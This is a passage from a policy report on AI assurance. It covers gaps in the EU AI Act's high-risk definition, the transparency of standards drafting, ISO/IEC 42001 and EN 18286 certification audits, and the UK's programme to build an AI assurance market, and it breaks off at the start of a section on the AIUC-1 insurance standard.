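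The amendment did not address the other main criticism, which concerns the definition of high risk. AI in a product is high-risk only if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that legislators mostly did not have AI in mind when they wrote those laws. Adding AI may make a product dangerous when it was previously safe enough to need no outside check, but the AI Act will not treat the AI as high-risk unless the product law changes.

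The most serious example Jacobs and colleagues give is custom-made medical devices. Software made for an individual patient might guide a treatment decision where an error could be fatal. The medical device rules place such software in their highest risk class, but they do not require a third party to assess custom-made devices unless these are implants. The AI in the device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, and its maker does not have to meet the Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably did not intend this.

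Borrowing existing procedures spares a lift manufacturer from taking the same lift through two assessments, and medical device law has other safeguards for custom-made products. But the Act could avoid duplicate assessments without exempting dangerous systems from its substantive requirements. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding a rule that AI in the highest-risk devices counts as high-risk regardless of who assesses the device. The article warrants some caution because an accreditation body may gain work when the law requires more outside assessment, but this gap follows directly from the wording of the two laws.

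### Private committees and public law

The checklist's requirement for clear and reproducible tests is harder to meet when the legal requirement concerns fundamental rights. A standard on testing hiring tools for bias, for instance, may have to specify whether to compare all applicants or only the qualified ones. The Certification Working Group wanted governments to make such choices, but in the EU a private committee writes the first draft, and the public cannot look up who employs its members.

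Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the drafting process should meet the openness requirements that apply to lawmaking, citing a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and a 2024 judgment that gave the public a right to see certain standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests, because it believed a few large companies dominated the work.

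The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. She asked the Commission how it monitored the drafting, and had her staff inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025).

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access does not extend to drafts and minutes. It said releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. It added that companies are the main users of standards.

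On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, one of the complaint's main concerns, and a count of members doesn't show who has the time to attend meetings and write the text. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations.

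Some outside groups have real influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund this participation, giving the confederation about €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million for standards work of all kinds.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November and found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency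 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public two days later.

The review that Anjinho relied on is a safeguard, but it comes after the committee has made its choices. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but each refusal would leave providers without one for longer, and the December 2027 deadline will make refusals harder. If outsiders knew whom the committee's experts worked for, they could question a choice while the committee was still making it.

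The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, and her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. The Commission has more leverage over them because it helps fund them, writes the requests for standards, and already requires a report every six months on how they have involved different interests. It could ask for that report to include the experts' employers and clients, although CEN and CENELEC would probably have to relax their confidentiality rules first.

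## ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as certificates of how a company manages AI

EN 18286, the first of CEN and CENELEC's overdue AI Act standards, came out in July 2026. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI should build the quality management system that the Act requires. By then, several of the largest AI companies held certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an older and more general standard. Both are management system standards, so they cover how an organisation runs its work rather than how well its AI performs. Only EN 18286 has a legal role under the Act.

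### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The standard requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, choose measures to deal with them, and keep records. It must then monitor whether the measures work, audit itself regularly and fix the problems it finds.

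An annex lists possible measures, called controls. According to 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, from a company that sells AI voice agents, the annex has 38 controls in nine groups, such as data, the life cycle of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation can leave out a control, but it must give its reasons in a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it uses.

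The standard sets no limits on how an AI system may behave, so the vendor of a CV-screening tool has to decide how to test the tool for bias and what result to accept. One vendor might accept an impact ratio of 0.7 for women while another requires 0.9, and both could earn the same certificate. An auditor can object if the limit contradicts the vendor's own policy or impact assessment, but the standard contains no number to compare it with.

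### How a certification audit proceeds

Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies and certify them. They follow a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and since July 2025 additional rules for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many clauses of both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers that want its accreditation.

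Suppose the screening vendor applies for a certificate and proposes a scope that covers the design and operation of its screening tool but not its interview chatbot. The certifier must check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also ask whether the vendor will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it can't audit properly without this material, the audit can't take place until the vendor provides access. The rules leave that decision to the certifier, so a vendor could look for one that asks to see less.

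The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the vendor's documents, including its risk assessment and statement of applicability, and judge whether the vendor is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, they check whether the vendor's staff do what the documents describe. They might pick one release of the tool, ask for its bias test, and interview the manager who approved it. They don't have to test the tool themselves. They may do part of the work remotely if they have analysed the risks of doing so.

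Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. If the vendor's procedure requires a bias test before every release and the auditors find one release without a test, they would probably record a minor nonconformity. If nobody has run the test for a year, it would be a major one, because the management system is no longer working as intended. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier must verify that the vendor has corrected a major nonconformity before it issues a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the vendor's plan for correcting it.

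The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once in each of the first two years and does a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Between visits, the vendor must report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or a major change in its processes. A new model doesn't necessarily count as such a change, so a vendor that updates its tool every week could release about 50 versions between two visits without reporting any of them.

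### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), deals mainly with the certifier's competence and independence. According to the clauses in NABCB's checklist, each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems.

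The audit team as a whole must know about data quality, bias and machine learning methods. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Tracing harm is valuable because it starts from what an AI system did to somebody, whereas most of an audit starts from the company's procedures.

Some of the requirements are less demanding than they appear. The person who makes the final decision on a certificate needs only general knowledge of AI if someone else with the full qualifications has reviewed the audit report. Team leaders normally need experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after 2025 they can substitute audits of information security. A new standard has few experienced auditors, so this exception was hard to avoid, but some early teams may have leaders who are new to auditing AI.

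The independence rules are stricter than the general ones. A certifier can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and can't perform their internal audits under another name. It can run public training courses if they contain only generic, publicly available information. It can't outsource the audits to another organisation, but it can hire individual auditors on contract. In the breast implant case, most of TÜV's auditors came from a sister company that had grown close to the manufacturer. The ban on outsourcing should make such an arrangement harder.

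ISO/IEC 42006 also sets how certifiers calculate audit time, and they can't shorten the total by dividing the work among more people. In Gujarat, plants paid auditors less than proper sampling cost, so requiring a minimum amount of work is a sensible protection against very cheap certificates. Certifiers must have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. But clients still choose and pay the certifier, and neither rulebook provides for a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the checks.

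### How BSI became accredited

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) developed its programme for accrediting these certifiers through a pilot. Its assessors watched certifiers carry out audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing and another 12 had begun.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) was the first body to gain UKAS accreditation for certifying AI management systems. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November, but later accounts date it to January 2026, when the testing industry association BMTA reported it in *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). UKAS said the accreditation confirmed BSI's competence, impartiality and consistency after an assessment that continued beyond the pilot. A second British certifier, ISOQAR, had gained accreditation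 by March, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

BSI was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for the standard, but it already had accreditation from the Dutch body RvA and had issued its first certificate, to KPMG Australia, in late 2024. ISO/IEC 42006 did not exist then, so a buyer looking at an early certificate should check whether the certifier has since audited the company under the new rules. BSI added a third accreditation, from the American body ANAB, in March 2026 (BSI, 2026).

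BSI warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited companies selling AI audits when it announced the British accreditation. The warning is reasonable, because ISO's rules don't stop an unaccredited firm from issuing a certificate. BSI also benefits from the warning, because it certifies companies, publishes the British edition of EN 18286 and sells training. In 2025 it was also seeking designation as a notified body under the AI Act.

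### Who holds certificates, and for what

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. The companies' own pages support some of these entries better than others.

Anthropic says its certificate came from Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register also lists the certificate (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025). IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

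CEPA's claim that OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is doubtful. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and privacy (ISO/IEC 27701) but none for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO standards, also without ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA's article appeared after EN 18286 came out, so OpenAI may have obtained the certificate between 28 July and the article's publication, or CEPA may have confused it with another ISO certificate. A buyer can check by asking OpenAI for the certificate.

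Microsoft's certificates show why the scope matters. One covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, the assistants in its office software. Another covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which customers use models from Microsoft and other companies. Microsoft says the certifier Mastermind issued the second certificate.

Suppose the screening vendor builds its tool on a model from that service. The certificate covers how Microsoft manages the service, which may include how it assesses risks and responds to incidents. It does not cover the screening tool or how another company trained the model. An employer who reads "built on ISO/IEC 42001 certified AI" in the vendor's brochure therefore learns nothing about how the vendor tests for bias.

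The rules are meant to prevent this misunderstanding. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every certificate must include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids companies to suggest that a management system certificate covers a product. But these rules bind the certified company through its contract with the certifier, so they don't apply to the screening vendor if it has no certificate of its own.

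A certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability that the certifier used. Without the statement itself, an outsider can't tell which of the 38 controls the company left out. A certifier must confirm a client's scope and whether its certificate is still valid when asked, but it must keep almost everything else confidential unless the client agrees to release it. Microsoft makes both its certificate and its audit report for Microsoft 365 available to customers.

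### EN 18286 and its legal effect

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for complying with the Act. These must cover design, testing, data management, changes to the system, monitoring after the sale, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Providers also have to keep records and specify who is responsible for what.

EN 18286 turns these duties into a management system. The October draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Its chapters cover an AI system from first design to use by customers, and an annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. The final version covers the same subjects, according to BSI.

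| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Goal | The organisation's own AI policy and objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Who decides what to include | The organisation, with reasons for each control it omits | Largely the Act |
| Outside check | Private certifier, at least yearly | Notified body for some biometric and product AI; none before sale for most other high-risk uses |
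| Cited under the AI Act | No | Yes, since October 2026 |

ISO's management standards define "risk" as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If a screening tool wrongly rejects a few disabled applicants each month, this may hardly affect the vendor's objectives, but it is serious for the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of effects on individuals, so a careful vendor would notice the problem under either standard. However, the vendor has more freedom to accept the result under ISO/IEC 42001.

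According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026. The European Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal later, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, applicable from 14 October. A company that followed the standard in August therefore had good guidance but no presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no such citation for the Act, so a certificate for it gives no presumption of conformity. A vendor can show the certificate to a market surveillance authority as evidence that it takes its duties seriously, but the authority does not have to accept it as proof of compliance with any part of Article 17. Under the general rulebook for certifiers, "a management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit".

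The vendor of a hiring tool assesses itself, so the legal effect of EN 18286 does not depend on a certificate either. A certifier may offer the vendor a voluntary EN 18286 certificate, which could reassure customers but would not strengthen the presumption of conformity.

It is not entirely clear how far that presumption extends. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission described it as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims that the standard will help companies demonstrate conformity especially with Article 17, which is about the provider. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as a good way to meet Article 17, whatever the exact form of the presumption, but that does not mean the standard also covers the other articles.

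The difference matters most for biometrics. A company that has applied only EN 18286 would still need a notified body to assess its face-recognition software, because it has not applied harmonised standards for data, accuracy or human oversight.

Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can extend their existing management system to meet EN 18286. BSI recommends using the table in EN 18286 that shows how the two standards correspond. A certified vendor might, for example, keep its risk register and training records and add a procedure for reporting serious incidents within the Act's deadlines. CEPA expects many companies to use both standards, because customers outside Europe recognise the ISO certificate, but warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost.

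### Process against behaviour

Critics object that a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still release a harmful system. CEPA concedes that the certificates don't guarantee accurate answers, freedom from bias or protection against misuse. EN 18286 on its own has the same weakness, because a provider can document a poor test as thoroughly as a good one.

Defenders of these certificates can answer that nobody could test every AI system in depth. In Singapore's pilot, many pairs of companies and testers spent 50 to 100 hours on a single application. At that rate, a bank with 200 applications would need at least 10,000 hours for one round of tests, and would have to repeat some of them after each significant update. An auditor can instead examine how the bank decides what to test, check a sample of its decisions, and use much the same method at a hospital. Alexandru Voica of the AI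 video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given his company a structure for managing AI risks, while rigid laws struggled to keep up with the technology.

This repeatability explains why process audits are common, but it doesn't make them informative about how a system behaves. They are best at catching neglect, such as when a company has no one in charge of incidents or never checks its tool after launch. They are much weaker when a company has tested its system and accepted a bad result, or when its tests miss the fault.

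Auditors could get better evidence of behaviour without testing every system. In the breast implant case, comparing gel purchases with the number of implants would have exposed the fraud. An AI auditor could compare the log of software releases with the dates of bias tests. If the vendor released its tool 14 times and has nine test reports, at least five releases had no test of their own. The auditor could also pick one report at random and ask the vendor to rerun the test while she watches.

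According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a management system certificate can form part of a product certification scheme, so that the product assessor doesn't have to repeat the same work. For a screening tool, the certificate could support the claim that the vendor will keep testing future versions, while a separate test shows how the current version treats applicants. Buyers of high-risk tools should ask for both the certificate and the test results.

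### Evidence from older management standards

Older management standards have existed long enough for researchers to compare certified and uncertified organisations. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, using data on more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulated as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for past pollution and compliance and tried to correct for facilities choosing whether to get certified.

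Results for the quality standard ISO 9001 are more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies in a matched sample. Certified companies were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. The evidence was much weaker for safety, which was not the standard's main purpose. Certified companies' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

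Neither study assigned certificates at random, whereas Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat, so well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification and would perhaps have improved anyway. Still, the pollution study is a reasonable argument against dismissing process certificates as paperwork.

The finding applies only partly to AI. The American facilities were already subject to a strict pollution law, so they could use its limits as targets for their management systems. A screening vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have no numerical limit on bias except its own. The researchers could also measure pollution separately from certification, but nobody has comparable figures on the harm that AI systems cause at certified and uncertified companies.

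The AI Act could supply some of those figures. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, and researchers could compare the reports from companies with and without certificates. But a certified company may report more incidents simply because it looks for them.

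## The United Kingdom's programme to build an assurance market

Since 2021, British governments of both main parties have tried to build a market in which companies buy AI assurance because they find it useful. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and no general British law requires companies to have their AI systems assessed.

The UK government set out the idea in the 2021 roadmap by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The case was partly economic, because accountancy and cyber security had both given rise to large service industries. The British cyber security industry alone employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019.

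The analogy omits why customers pay in those older markets. The law requires larger British companies to have their accounts audited, and a company that neglects cyber security may itself be hacked. But a company whose CV-screening tool wrongly rejects people may lose nothing, because the applicants bear the harm.

In November 2023 the Conservative government hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to research the market for £159,725 (Contracts Finder, 2023). A year later, under a Labour government, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the results in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The department concluded that both demand and supply were below their potential, and promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024. The roadmap came out in September 2025.

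### What the billion pounds counts

DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). GVA is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms.

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that DSIT calls in-house adopters. The specialists contribute £0.36 billion, so nearly two thirds of the total comes from the other firms. The estimate covers consulting, training and software tools as well as testing AI systems, and it leaves out universities and non-profit organisations. It is therefore a poor guide to how much British companies spend on independent audits.

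The roadmap gives two counts of firms: 524 in the minister's foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction, which cites the same 2024 study. The UK government does not explain the difference, and no combination of DSIT's four groups adds up to 161. The smaller number may leave out foreign companies that sell assurance in Britain, but that is a guess. The 524 figure is safer to use because DSIT breaks it down by type of firm and the £1.01 billion refers to the same group of firms.

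DSIT also reported that the number of specialists had risen from 17 in a 2023 study to 84. Some of that growth is probably real, but the figures come from separate studies, and a wider definition or more thorough search could account for part of it.

### £6.53 billion or £18.8 billion

Both official forecasts for 2035 are in GVA, but they rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says the market could reach £6.53 billion if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many current barriers remain. The roadmap's forecast of £18.8 billion is based on the assumption that Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread adoption of AI.

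From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow about 18% a year for 11 years to reach the lower forecast and about 30% a year to reach the higher one. Either rate would be hard to sustain for that long. Ministers have also described the higher figure inconsistently. The foreword says "over £18.8 billion", as if it were a minimum, while DSIT's statement to Parliament, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, says "as much as £18.8 billion".

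The whole British AI sector generated £11.8 billion of GVA in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. Under the higher forecast, AI assurance would be considerably larger in 2035 than the AI sector was in 2024. That is possible, since the sector's GVA had doubled in a year, but it depends heavily on British businesses taking up AI. Better auditors would contribute to this growth only if they made businesses more willing to adopt AI. The government believes they would, but has not measured the effect.

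*AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*, published by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, separately forecasts a similar figure for 2030 rather than 2035. The forecast depends on British firms winning a share of a global market worth $276 billion.

### Four barriers, all on the supply side

The roadmap names four barriers to a good market in third-party assurance: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

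Customers have little to help them judge the quality of AI assurance. Some organisations certify people in AI assurance, but the UK government found none that UKAS had accredited. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum study as suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. DSIT's earlier, more careful account of the study made clear that some of these tools only mention or recommend such a measure.

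Skills are a problem because an assessor may need to understand machine learning, the law and the industry that uses the system. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. "There's no university course for this," one practitioner says in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

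Assessors also struggle to get information. Some companies refuse to share it, some have never recorded how they built or changed their systems, and others hand over more than the assessor needs, which creates a security risk. One remedy is a secure computing environment in which an assessor can test a system without taking away the model or the data. The government's AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and the non-profit organisation OpenMined.

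A related barrier limits innovation in assurance. Assessors need new methods as AI becomes more capable, but outside firms rarely see how developers build their models, and investors have little reason to fund the research. Developers have this knowledge, which may be why they are the largest group of assurance suppliers. However, members of the public in DSIT's focus groups did not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

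The list omits weak demand, which DSIT had treated as a main problem ten months earlier. Frontier Economics had identified five areas where policy could help, including incentives for companies to use assurance. The roadmap offers almost no such incentives beyond possible funding for some pilot projects.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance, all of which involve checking the assessor. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

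| Route | What someone checks | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify people | Whether an individual has the skills to assess AI | A firm can show customers that its staff are qualified | It needs training courses and agreement on what an assessor should know |
| Certify processes | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, meets a standard | Audits by different firms become more consistent | It is slow and costly, and may fix a method before experts agree on it |
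| Accredit firms | Whether a firm is competent and impartial in a defined kind of assessment | Customers abroad may recognise the result | Few suitable standards exist, and firms' services vary widely |

Suppose a small firm audits screening tools for bias. Under the first route, its auditors would pass an examination. Under the second, the firm would get a quality mark for its bias-audit procedure and might need a new one whenever it improved the procedure. The government cites cyber security, where Common Criteria certification took an average of six months to a year and many firms declined it because of the price. Under the third, UKAS would examine the firm, but only if a standard defined what a competent bias auditor does.

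The government chose to start with the people who assure AI systems, mainly because the other two routes depend more on technical standards. Those standards are still incomplete, so certifying a process might suggest a consensus that does not exist. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had also called for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and Britain had a recent model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for cyber security. The government thought a regulated profession would be premature, so it planned to begin with a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. Certification would come later, probably starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

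This order is reasonable, but there is also no agreement on how to certify people. For *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should do the certifying. *Going pro?* therefore recommends separate certification tracks, so that someone who audits financial software would not need the same certificate as someone who audits social media.

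A personal certificate also does little to change the auditor's incentives. The New York auditor who used random numbers as test data might have passed a statistics examination. Most British "third-party" assessors work under contract to the company they assess. Groves and colleagues would call them second parties, because they reserve "third party" for reviewers with no such contract. A profession can help by expelling members who mislead the public, but under a voluntary scheme an expelled auditor could go on selling audits to customers who don't insist on hiring members.

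Accreditation has moved faster than the government expected. UKAS accredited two certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 before work on the new profession had properly begun.

### What exists a year later

The consortium meant to create the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS chairs it, and the technology trade association techUK leads its Industry Advisory Group, which represents companies that build, buy and use AI.

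| Promise of September 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consortium to develop a profession | At work since June |
| Voluntary code of ethics | In progress |
| Skills and competencies framework | In progress |
| Map of the information assessors need | In progress |
| Professional certification | Planned for later |
| £11 million innovation fund, open to applicants from spring 2026 | Centre for AI Measurement set up; applications apparently not yet open |

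Most of these entries come from techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference at the end of September. The code, the framework and the map are all tasks for the consortium's first year, so they are not late by its own timetable. But in autumn 2026, the UK programme offered buyers no more help in choosing an auditor than it had a year earlier.

BCS already sells professional qualifications, so it could gain if companies come to expect certified assessors. Its deputy president was still publicly arguing for professionalisation in September, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*. Similarly, when the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed people from several organisations, each suggested that their own was the best one to develop standards.

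In January 2026 the government announced the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards. The centre is supposed to develop reliable ways of measuring AI systems and help companies test new assurance tools. The programme's funding is harder to trace. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes it as part of the £11 million.

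The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a price of £10.5 million before VAT for four years from April 2026. The contract went to one laboratory without competition, on the grounds that no reasonable alternative existed. If the money comes out of the £11 million fund, only about £500,000 remains for other recipients, and with VAT the contract costs more than the whole fund. However, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed an active £11 million fund in July, and techUK's September programme included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The government may have found separate money for the centre. If it did not, most of a fund intended to support many new ideas has gone to a single laboratory.

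The contract's modest published targets require NPL to produce at least three research outputs a year and run a few events and joint projects. None of the targets concerns whether a tool works or whether any assurance firm uses it. Still, the centre could be the most useful part of the programme, because a national measurement laboratory is well placed to check whether two testers would reach the same result on one application, which Singapore's pilot never did.

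### After Starmer

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, the department that had run the programme. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Burnham spread technology policy across several departments and scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme, so he could easily have scrapped the assurance programme too.

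The programme appears to have survived. The consortium was still working in late September, and NPL's contract runs until March 2030. The people in charge are also largely the same. Kanishka Narayan, who backed both the measurement centre and the consortium as AI minister, kept the AI brief and now attends cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). Lord Vallance, who presented the roadmap to the House of Lords, became chair of the prime minister's new AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, 2026, *AI to power change at the heart of government*).

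This is evidence that the work has continued, but it is weaker than a new commitment to fund the next stage. The government's website now marks the roadmap as published by the Starmer government. The new government's emphasis may also be shifting towards the most capable models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave the AI Security Institute a significant role in shaping technical standards in October and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

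### Whether companies will buy audits they do not need

The roadmap would improve the supply of assessors but would not oblige anyone to hire them. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*, an account of the *Going pro?* interviews with people who work in the field, reports that interviewees saw too little incentive for companies to adopt assurance without regulation and, in particular, rules on who is liable for harm. One, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought making audits compulsory for many companies would be the most straightforward way to create a profession. The fifteen interviewees can't represent the whole industry, and several would gain from compulsory audits, but they know why potential clients turn down assurance.

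One argument for voluntary growth is that the market reached £1 billion without a general duty in Britain to be audited. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, investors now ask for evidence of assurance before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK gives no figures, and many of its members sell or buy these services, but the mechanism is plausible because a bank that refuses to buy an untested tool can make the vendor get an audit even if the law doesn't require one.

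Some of this demand comes from foreign laws rather than voluntary choice. DSIT cites research by a forum of British regulators which found that more customers were seeking assurance because of such laws, including the EU's AI Act and New York's bias audit law. The delay to the EU's high-risk rules may therefore reduce demand in Britain for a while, and the rules' reliance on self-assessment will limit it even once they apply.

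The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the three-point seat belt as an example of voluntary success. A Volvo engineer designed it in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent. The institute contrasts this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company used its internal standards to cover up misconduct. The seat belt example supports the case for regulation at least as well as the case for voluntary action. British law required carmakers to fit belts from 1965 but did not require drivers to wear them until 1983, so a good voluntary design still needed legislation before everyone used it.

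A legal duty would create demand for audits, but not necessarily for good ones. Those in Gujarat and New York led to many cheap or uninformative audits. A voluntary buyer who needs the findings, such as a hospital deciding whether to trust a summariser, has more reason to want an accurate audit than a company that only needs a document to show a regulator.

Voluntary demand for assurance will probably grow where the buyer would also suffer if the system failed, and stay weak where the harm would fall on others. DSIT found that most British customers buy assurance to protect their reputation, but a rejected job applicant who never learns that a tool was biased can't damage anyone's reputation. Economists call this kind of problem an externality, and it is one of the four market failures Frontier Economics identified. Better-qualified auditors do not fix it. The evidence that assurance helps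 the people affected is also thin. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) summarises a later report by the institute, which found limited evidence that current approaches work and a continued reliance on self-assessment.

As a compromise, the Social Market Foundation's paper proposed a three-year path to mandatory AI assurance standards coordinated with the EU and the United States. This would give assessors time to train and companies a reason to prepare. Ministers have so far preferred to regulate most AI through the existing rules for each use. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan repeated that position in a written answer and did not promise such a requirement.

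The government could create some demand without a new law by requiring independent assessments of the high-risk AI it buys. In 2024 DSIT planned to make a tool called AI Management Essentials part of public procurement. But the tool is a questionnaire that suppliers complete about themselves, so it would give independent assessors no work unless the government also asked someone to check the answers.

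## AIUC-1 as a private standard tied to insurance

Insurers may have a stronger reason than most buyers to want honest assessments of AI, because they pay when an insured system goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, built its business on this idea. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and sells insurance for agents that meet it. An agent can carry out tasks such as issuing a refund, so its mistakes can cost money directly.

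AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026 and that one of its founders was Anthropic's first product hire. These ties could matter if AIUC has to judge agents that run on Anthropic's models.

### What the standard requires

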